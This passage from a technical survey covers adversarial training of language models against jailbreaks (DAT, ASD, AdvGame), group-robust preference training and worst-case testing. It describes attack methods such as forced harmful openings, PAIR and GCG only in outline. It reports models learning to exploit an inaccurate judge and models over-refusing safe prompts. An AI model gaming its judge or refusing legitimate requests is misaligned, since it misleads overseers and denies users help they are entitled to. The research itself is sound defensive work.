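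Hu and colleagues did this for 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing safeguards. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each request, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies. During training, they ran the embedding search around each of these 1,600 prompts.

The paper also gives a bound on the error from using generated prompts. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that naturally precede harmful replies, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

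$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. This distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most $0.2M$, a tenth of the full range of the loss.

The bound offers limited protection against an attacker because it concerns an average over natural prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts that are rare in that distribution. It also assumes training on unfiltered samples from the diffusion model, whereas Hu and colleagues kept only the 16 most effective of every 1,000. This selection helped: among models with equal compliance, those trained on the most effective prompts withstood diffusion-generated attacks on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for those trained on the 16 least effective.

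They tested the finished models with five kinds of attack on 100 other harmful requests. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of these requests for which at least one of the five attacks obtained a harmful answer. The table also gives results on XSTest, a test by Röttger and colleagues that contains 250 safe prompts resembling harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The XSTest score is the share of these prompts that the model answers.

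| Training | Requests broken, Llama3-8B | Requests broken, Qwen2.5-14B | XSTest, Llama3-8B | XSTest, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 0.660 | 0.748 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 93% | 0.464 | 0.544 |
| MixAT (text and embedding attacks) | 77% | 75% | 0.456 | 0.388 |
| DAT | 36% | 18% | 0.464 | 0.464 |

Llama3-8B answered the same share of safe prompts whether it was trained with DAT or continuous adversarial training, but DAT more than halved the share of broken requests. Better coverage therefore brought a large gain without further over-refusal (refusing or blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one). Compared with the original models, though, DAT substantially increased refusals of safe prompts. Of the 250 safe prompts, Llama3-8B refused 49 more after DAT, and Qwen2.5-14B refused 71 more.

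In further tests on Llama3-8B, each half of the method protected against a different kind of attack. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on diffusion prompts without the embedding search, diffusion-generated attacks succeeded on 23% of requests, but Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, succeeded on 88%. With continuous adversarial training, diffusion-generated attacks succeeded on 88% and Best-of-N on none. With DAT, which combines the two, diffusion-generated attacks succeeded on 32% and Best-of-N again on none.

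The test favours DAT because it was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the diffusion-generated attacks, although for different harmful requests. The other methods never trained on such prompts, and this attack accounts for nearly all their broken requests. The attack is still a realistic threat, because diffusion prompts written for Llama3-8B also worked on five other models more often than two standard attacks did. But we can't tell from the table how DAT would do against natural prompts from a different source.

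Designers can also choose a less severe version of DAT. Hu and colleagues varied the weight on ordinary prompts and the number of search steps, and found that DAT could keep compliance on XSTest close to the original model's while resisting diffusion-generated attacks about as well as earlier methods did.

### Recovering after a harmful start

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Training a model to begin with "Sorry, I can't do that" also trains it to continue from that opening, but may not train it to continue a reply that begins "Sure, here is". Someone who runs an open model can write the start of the reply themselves, and an ordinary attack may also cause the model to begin with "Sure, here is".

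Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe this with a recovery probability $r(\tilde x,w)$, the chance that the model ends up refusing after an attacked prompt $\tilde x$ and the opening words $w$ of its reply. They prove that training on a fixed refusal does not determine this probability for openings outside that refusal. Suppose two versions of a model each begin 1% of their replies to an attacked prompt with the same compliant opening. After that opening, one version always goes on to refuse and the other never does. Both can have the same training loss, and their overall refusal rates differ by at most 1 percentage point. If an attacker supplies the opening, however, their refusal rates are 100% and 0%.

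DAT penalises a harmful example by making its next word less likely, but the model can continue with a different word and still give harmful help. Both results assume that the model's behaviour after one opening can vary independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network the same weights produce both, so training on one opening may improve behaviour after others. The proofs show only that the training objective does not guarantee this improvement.

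Their alternative, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), trains the model on openings it produces itself. Each training cycle works as follows:

1. A set of attacks searches for prompts that break the current model, in about 228,000 attempts.
2. The model, acting as the "student", replies to one of the successful prompts.
3. A frozen copy of the same model, the "teacher", receives the original request without the attack. For Llama-3-8B, it also receives an instruction to refuse.
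4. At each point in the student's reply, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

The last step uses only replies that an automated judge rates as harmful. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position $t$, the loss is based on the KL divergence $D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$, which is large when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher rates as unlikely. Even partway through a harmful answer, the teacher may assign higher probability to words that lead back to a refusal, so the student learns to return to refusing.

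Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the student's and teacher's recovery probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the expected sum of the divergences over the rest of the reply. If $K$ is 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. But because $K$ is a sum over tokens, a divergence of just 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K=2$, which makes the bound 1, the largest possible difference. The training loss averages the divergences instead of adding them up, so a small loss does not guarantee recovery. The bound is also of little use if the teacher rarely recovers.

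For comparison, they tested the original models, the published DAT models and their own with the same attacks:

| Training | Requests broken, Qwen2.5-14B | XSTest, Qwen2.5-14B | Requests broken, Llama-3-8B | XSTest, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 0.840 | 100% | 0.800 |
| DAT | 44% | 0.500 | 47% | 0.424 |
| ASD | 14% | 0.312 | 8% | 0.440 |
| DAT followed by ASD | 1% | 0.352 | not tested | not tested |

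ASD reduced the number of broken requests on both models. Llama-3-8B also complied with slightly more safe prompts under ASD than under DAT. Qwen2.5-14B was more robust under ASD than under DAT, but it answered 47 fewer of the 250 safe prompts.

The evidence that ASD works by teaching recovery is mixed. In a separate test, the researchers forced each model to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT's model had stopped refusing directly by eight forced tokens, while ASD's model still refused in a substantial share of cases. On Llama-3-8B, after eight forced tokens, DAT's model refused more often than ASD's (16% against 6%), and both gave harmful help 9% of the time. DAT's model often repeated itself or stopped, which helps neither ordinary users nor attackers. ASD's lower rate of broken requests on Llama-3-8B must therefore be at least partly due to something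 other than recovery.

The two methods also differ in how their models refuse. Of 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests from DAT's version of Qwen2.5-14B, 99.66% were identical, while ASD's version gave 99,981 different replies. DAT had made one refusal much more likely than in the original model and other refusals less likely, which fits the argument that training on a fixed refusal teaches a model only one way to refuse.

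### Refusing safe requests

ASD lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only from 78.9% to 78.2%, so the fall in XSTest scores does not mean that the models lost knowledge. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss the change in how the model treats safe requests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues break down the refusals by type of prompt. The original Qwen2.5-14B refused 8% of safe questions that use a word with a harmless second meaning, such as "kill". DAT raised this to 20% and ASD to 68%. For figurative language, the rate rose from 4% to 28% with DAT and 64% with ASD. This pattern suggests that the models react to alarming words, but it does not establish how they decide. Some of the ASD model's refusals were partial. In one case, it said that ending a Python process was inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so.

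The term for ordinary requests keeps this problem from becoming much worse. In ASD, it compares the student with its frozen copy on harmless prompts. The researchers removed it for one training cycle on Llama-3-8B, using simpler settings than in their main run, and compared the result with a run that kept it. They did the same for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the teacher's complete replies:

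| Training | Requests broken | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| ASD, with the term | 98% | 0.756 |
| ASD, without it | 1% | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuning, with the term | 51% | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuning, without it | 4% | 0.012 |

After one cycle of ASD without the term, almost no attacks succeeded, because the model had learned to refuse everything that looked suspicious, including all 250 safe prompts. An attack success rate of 1% is therefore not evidence of good design unless the developer also reports how the model treats safe requests. Adding the term did not prevent over-refusal on its own. After three cycles of fine-tuning with it, attacks succeeded on only 2% of requests, but the XSTest score was 0.036.

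The model also answered fewer harmless requests as training continued. In the main run on Llama-3-8B, attacks broke 93% of requests after one cycle, 34% after three and 8% after seven. Over the same cycles, XSTest compliance fell from 0.732 to 0.600 and then 0.440. Further training brought no benefit, since attacks broke 14% of requests after nine cycles and 16% after ten. Akhondzadeh and colleagues reported the seventh cycle because it had the fewest broken requests of those they tested fully. They used the same 100 test requests to choose the cycle and to measure its result, so the 8% is probably slightly too low.

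Merzouk and colleagues tried to avoid over-refusal by leaving harmful requests out of training. Instead, they trained the model to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while the search pushed its activations towards agreement. Attack success on HarmBench fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak.

They then tested the model on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, their version refused 66%, and a version with standard LAT refused 99% at a comparable attack success rate. Similar resistance to attack can therefore come with very different amounts of over-refusal. A model that refuses two-thirds of such prompts would still frustrate users, although most of this over-refusal was present before the new training.

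These tests contain only prompts chosen because they are easy to mistake for harmful ones. They are useful for comparing models, but a company cannot use them to estimate how often its customers will receive needless refusals, because most customers rarely send such prompts.

### What the attacker gains

DAT and ASD use existing search methods to find attacks. A designer can also train a second language model to write them, as in the robot experiments where an adversary learned alongside the robot. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdvGame. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its basic intent. The defender receives only the rewritten version. It should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by engaging with the user and offering safe, related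 information.

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game, the simplest choice, makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker gets the defender to produce gibberish, the defender loses and the attacker wins, because gibberish is neither a useful answer nor a good deflection.

They instead swap the attacker's rewards between the two kinds of request. For a harmful request, the attacker gains if the defender answers it. For a harmless one, the attacker gains if the defender deflects it. The following table simplifies all the rewards to 0 or 1:

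| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Deflection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Deflection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With swapped rewards, the attacker gains nothing from gibberish. It is rewarded only when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse, which are the mistakes the designer wants to correct. Minimax regret solved a similar problem in the maze experiments, where an opponent rewarded only for the agent's failure could set impossible tasks.

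The game is now general-sum because neither side gains from gibberish, but they share no other interest. The attacker still tries to cause errors at every turn, so AdvGame does not model a user like the customer with the scratched kettle, who would also benefit from a quick settlement.

In AdvGame, a judge model compares two replies and picks the better one instead of scoring each reply separately, because language models are more reliable at comparing replies than at scoring them. The judge also checks that the attacker's rewrite keeps the intent of the original request, and a rewrite that fails this check cannot win against one that passes.

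Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues in which one model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues also object to using one model for both roles, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is not a safe defender. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Lower is better in the first five rows and higher in the last three.

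| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN, prepared attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR, run on each model | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
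| GCG, run on each model | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| WildJailbreak, safe prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard, general usefulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame resisted most attacks better than Self-RedTeam and scored much higher on Arena-Hard, which compares the quality of answers to general requests. It did worse against the DAN prompts on Llama and slightly worse against GCG on Qwen. GCG produces text that people would not write, and AdvGame trains only against readable attacks. The designers suggest using a separate filter for unreadable ones.

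AdvGame hardly changed the Qwen model's XSTest score and raised the Llama model's, probably partly because the attacker is also trained to make harmless requests look suspicious, so the defender learns to answer them. However, the Llama model's compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on WildJailbreak's safe prompts, which are structured like jailbreaks but have a harmless purpose. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to generate many such prompts. They suggest adding some to the training data but did not test this.

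None of the tested variants changed only the attacker's reward back to zero-sum, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from swapping the rewards. The nearest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does, but keeps the swapped rewards and separate models. On Qwen, attacks against this version succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Learning from comparisons instead of scores, as the full method does, lowered these rates to 4.7% and 8.5%, so it accounts for much of the gain, at least on HarmBench.

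Other training details also mattered more than one might expect from game theory. AdvGame generates its training examples with an average of the models' recent weights, which makes learning more stable. Removing this averaging raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%, while stopping the attacker from improving raised it only to 16.6%.

### An earlier case against zero-sum training

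Alexander Robey and colleagues had argued in 2023 that adversarial training of classifiers should not be zero-sum, but for a different reason. Mitchell (2023), in *Enhancing AI robustness for more secure and reliable systems*, describes their proposal, in which the defender minimises an upper bound on the classification error while the attacker maximises the error itself through the classifier's margins. A margin is the gap between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong label and the correct one.

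An upper bound suits the defender because lowering it limits how large the error can be. It is less suitable for the attacker, since a higher bound does not have to mean more errors. Suppose a classifier has three labels, and an attacker can choose between two changes to a photograph. These probabilities are invented:

| Change | Correct label | First wrong label | Second wrong label | Usual training loss |
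|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so an attacker who maximises it picks change A, even though the classifier still gets the photograph right. Change B has a lower loss but causes a mistake, so an attacker who looked at margins would choose it. Training against the first attacker therefore prepares the defender for the wrong change.

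Robey and colleagues kept the attacker's aim fully opposed to the defender's and changed only how each side measures success during training. Paulus and colleagues changed what counts as success for the attacker. Neither argument depends on users being partly opposed to the system. In both cases, the zero-sum formula fails because it trains the attacker to pursue something other than the mistakes that matter.

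### Small models, fixed attacks and automated judges

These experiments use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that anyone can download. Researchers need that access because searches over embeddings and activations use internal values that companies do not reveal for their private models. A company could apply the same methods to its own larger models, but these experiments cannot show how much robustness it would gain or how many safe requests its models would start refusing. The experiments also test the model alone, without the monitoring a company might add.

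The results depend heavily on how well the attacks are implemented. Hu and colleagues reported that PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, broke none of the 100 requests on DAT's version of Qwen2.5-14B. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran their own implementation of PAIR on the same published model, it broke 35. This was the main reason the overall share of broken requests rose from 18% to 44%. Even adding a space between the request and the text that GCG appends lowered that attack's success on the original Qwen2.5-14B from 91% to 83%. All these figures are lower limits on what a determined attacker could do, since the attacks come from a fixed list with a fixed budget.

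With only 100 test requests, chance also noticeably affects the measured rates. A measured rate of 14% is consistent with a true rate between about 8% and 22% on similar requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained each version only once, so their results cannot show how much a second training run would differ.

Finally, the experiments use other language models to classify replies as harmful or not. In one test, ASD's model was forced to begin its reply by promising a blog post in favour of payday loans for gambling addicts, but it then wrote that addicts should never take such loans. The judge scored the reply 0.56, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the reply counted as harmful.

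An inaccurate judge can also undermine training. When Paulus and colleagues had their judge score replies one at a time instead of comparing them, rewards during training looked better for both attacker and defender. But attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, probably because the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

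## Training experiments: protecting the worst-served group of users

A model can also fail people who have no wish to attack it. Developers usually train a language model on the judgements of many people at once. If those people want different things, the model with the best average may serve some of them badly. Suppose 90% of the customers who use a shop's assistant want short answers and 10% want detailed ones. These invented scores measure how well two models satisfy each group:

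| Model | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.7 |

A designer who maximises the average chooses A, while one who applies maximin to the groups chooses B and accepts an average 0.06 lower. Under B, each majority customer loses 0.1 and each minority customer gains 0.3, so B would also have the higher average if the minority made up more than 25% of customers.

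### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

The training version of this criterion is group DRO. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples from group $g$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture cannot exceed the loss on its worst group, so the worst mixture consists of the worst-served group alone.

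Others had proposed the idea before Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted it to large neural networks. Their algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and alternates between two steps. In simplified form, these are

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\ell_h}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla_\theta\ell_g$$

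where $\ell_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, and $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of the steps. The first step shifts weight towards groups with high loss, and the second trains the model on the reweighted groups. If the loss is 1 minus the score, model A has losses of 0.1 and 0.6. With starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\eta=0.1$, the minority's weight would overtake the majority's after 44 rounds if the losses stayed the same. In practice the minority's loss falls as its weight rises, which slows the shift.

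Sagawa and colleagues tested this on tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. In one, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well by using the background.

At first, group DRO often helped little. A large network can memorise its training examples, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves the weights nothing to correct. On a task about hair colour, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with or without group DRO. The method worked once the researchers stopped training early or strongly penalised large network weights. The table gives the best version of each method, in percent:

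| Task | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| Whether two sentences agree | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points, while accuracy on the worst group rose by 11 to 41 points. Giving every group equal weight from the start worked nearly as well on the two image tasks. On the sentence task, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with equal weights, lower than with ordinary training, because small groups are not always the hardest to learn.

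Each example in these tasks has one correct answer, since a waterbird on land is still a waterbird. Protecting one group can harm another much more when people want different replies to the same question.

### One reward for everybody

Such disagreements arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labellers compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In the usual reward model, a labeller prefers reply $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

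If 90% of labellers always choose the short answer and 10% always choose the detailed one, the best single reward scores the short answer higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The language model then learns to favour short answers for everyone.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on how badly a single reward model fits a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the data shrinks. They measured the effect with two groups of labellers simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. With ten times as many labellers in the first group, it predicted 72% of that group's choices and 42% of the other's, which is worse than guessing.

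Their alternative learns several reward models by assigning each labeller to the model that best explains their choices, refitting each model to its own labellers, and repeating. The language model then trains in rounds, each time using the reward model for the group it currently serves worst.

In a small test, 80% of the simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because neither group minded what the other wanted.

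A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and three pairs of groups. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's, first by the standards of one group and then by those of the other:

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
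| Second | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

The maximin method is most fairly compared with the middle column, because it learned its rewards from equal numbers of labellers in each group. In that comparison the second group gains only 2 to 8 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 50 prompts. The first group appears to lose nothing under the maximin method. The results are stronger evidence that averaging harms a small minority than that maximin training corrects the harm.

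### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

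where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred reply more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the reference model does.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to this loss and also added the labeller's group to the prompt. An assistant given this information could provide detail only to the customers who wanted it, so nobody would have to choose between models A and B. But this depends on users truthfully stating their group.

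The experiments used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred reply was a country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, a version with a squared loss improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. It mostly gave more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. The design treats the most common answer as the view of the whole country, so it does not protect people who disagree with that answer.

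A designer without group labels can instead guard against every distribution of preferences close to the observed one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers two versions of DPO that do this, one measuring closeness by KL divergence and the other by Wasserstein distance. Ordinary DPO did worse when the evaluation rewards differed from the training rewards, and both robust versions did better across a range of tasks. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this approach to robust control, with shifts in preferences taking the place of shifts in transition probabilities. The Wasserstein version needs a measure of distance between comparisons, but that measure may not match people's sense of similarity, according to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

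### Noisy and hostile groups

The main objection to all these methods is that a high loss may come from wrong labels rather than neglect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct choice in every comparison. Under the KL version of DRO, a comparison's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$ and a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the labeled choice, the weight is proportional to $1/p$, so a mislabeled comparison counts 19 times as much as a correctly labeled one. If 5% of the comparisons are mislabeled, they carry half the total weight.

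Group DRO is less sensitive to scattered errors, because each one affects only its group's average. It is still vulnerable if the errors are concentrated in one group. If the shop had a third group whose labels were random, every model would score 0.5 on it. Model B's worst score would then be 0.5, the same as that of a model that scores only 0.55 for the other two groups, so maximin would rank the two models equally. Training would also keep raising the random group's weight without improving anything.

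Under minimax regret, the random group no longer affects the choice, because no model can do better on it. But the designer has to estimate the best achievable score, as in the maze experiments.

Using minimax regret instead of maximin does not solve the problem of a hostile group. Suppose some users want help with fraud. Model B refuses them and scores 0 by their standards, so under maximin it would rank below a poor model that scores 0.3 for everyone by helping with some of the frauds. B's refusals would also produce high regret, since a model could easily satisfy these users. The designer has to exclude these users from the uncertainty set based on what they want rather than how high their loss is.

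Sagawa and colleagues choose their groups in advance, partly to avoid training for implausible worst cases. Their experiments suggest that accuracy on the worst group can stay high even if the groups are somewhat wrong. MaxMin-RLHF is easier to manipulate because it infers its groups from the labellers' choices, and a coordinated set of labellers could look like a genuine minority.

A designer can also limit how much influence any group gains. Ramesh and colleagues describe a parameter that trades worst-group performance against average performance. If the objective is $1-\tau$ times the average score plus $\tau$ times the worst group's score, the shop prefers B to A once $\tau$ exceeds one sixth. A moderate value can therefore protect the minority without letting one bad group control all of training.

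### Labellers who misreport their preferences

Even labellers with legitimate aims may exaggerate to steer a model, much as college applicants inflate their scores in strategic classification. Suppose three labellers want answers of length 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each is less satisfied the further the answers are from the length they want. Maximin gives 0.4, halfway between the extremes. If the third labeller claims to want a length of 1, maximin gives 0.6, the length that labeller actually wants.

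A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a 2024 method that maximises a cautious estimate of the labellers' average welfare is strategyproof. In their example for the 2024 method, one labeller who disagrees with all the others exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about. This can bring average welfare close to zero even when a nearly ideal policy is available.

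Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ labellers, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a strategyproof method) can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare.

The proof treats training as an election. Under a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and the second does badly if both options are nearly worthless to everyone. More data does not help, because the limit comes from incentives rather than errors in estimating preferences. This limit is for the least favourable set of preferences, so it does not imply that a strategyproof method would usually lose this much.

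Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by adding assumptions and allowing a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of a reply, then uses the median for each feature. In the example of answer length, the median is 0.3, and the third labeller cannot raise it by claiming to want 1. However, 0.3 is further from what that labeller wants than maximin's 0.4, so the method resists exaggeration but leaves the worst-served person worse off than maximin would.

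The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The policy also approaches the best average welfare as the number of labellers grows, provided $n$ grows fast enough too. The proofs require rewards that are linear in known features, and policies that can set each feature independently. Real features often don't meet the second condition, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model.

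### Protection that later training can undo

A model may also lose what it learned in preference training, because businesses often fine-tune a model (train it further) for their own purposes. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat later fine-tuning as the worst case. Their method, FRPO, trains a policy $\pi$ so that its reward stays high for every policy $Q$ that fine-tuning could plausibly produce from it:

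$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\,D(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]$$

A further term keeps $\pi$ close to the original model. Using the same KL argument as in DRO, they replace the inner minimum with

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

which penalises policies that sometimes give very bad replies. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 for 80% of its replies and 0 for the rest, while another always earns 0.7. The first has the higher average, but with $\lambda=0.2$ it scores only 0.32, because fine-tuning could easily make its bad replies more common. With $\lambda=2$ it scores 0.76 and wins.

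Sabbaghi and colleagues compared FRPO with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximises average reward. They used each method to train two open models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals without learning less from fine-tuning. On the mathematics test, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% after fine-tuning and the GRPO version 55.5%.

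In another experiment, they trained a model on mathematics and then on programming. Before the programming stage, the models from both methods scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the FRPO model 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost identical. The most cautious setting, $\lambda=0.1$, kept only 54.6%, so a larger uncertainty set did not always give better protection.

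FRPO protects only against fine-tuning that stays within the radius $\rho$. The researchers chose $\rho$ based on ordinary fine-tuning, where models that moved further tended to lose their general usefulness. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards may accept that loss, so these results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

The method also has to sample bad replies to penalise them. Training of this kind typically samples 4 to 16 replies to each prompt, and a reply with a 1 in 1,000 probability appears in only about 1.6% of batches of 16. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second model to find low-reward replies that the first might give, and then make those replies less likely.

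In a small test, a model completed the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The completions were short enough for the researchers to calculate the exact probability of an offensive one. For replies of ordinary length, researchers can only estimate such probabilities. Standard reinforcement learning lowered the probability quickly at first and then made little progress. The new method kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward.

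## Adversarial tests: estimating a model's worst case

People can send a language model far more different messages than anyone could test, so researchers cannot measure its worst case directly. They can only put limits on it from two sides. Let $R$ be the share of harmful requests that stay blocked whatever an attacker does within some uncertainty set, such as every way of replacing up to five tokens. If attacks break 30 of 50 requests, $R$ is at most 40%. If a proof covers every change in the set for 10 of the 50, $R$ is at least 20%. In general,

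$$R_{\text{certified}}\;\le\;R\;\le\;R_{\text{attack}}$$

where $R_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of requests that survived the attacks somebody tried, and $R_{\text{certified}}$ is the share with a proof, which specialists call a certificate. Attacks can show only that the worst case is at least so bad. It takes a certificate to show that it is no worse than a stated limit.

### Searches that find nothing

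Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts of the same kind and they all fail. The success rate could still be 0.3%, because at that rate all 1,000 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 more attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation covers only the kind of attempt the tester made, and an attacker may find a more effective one.

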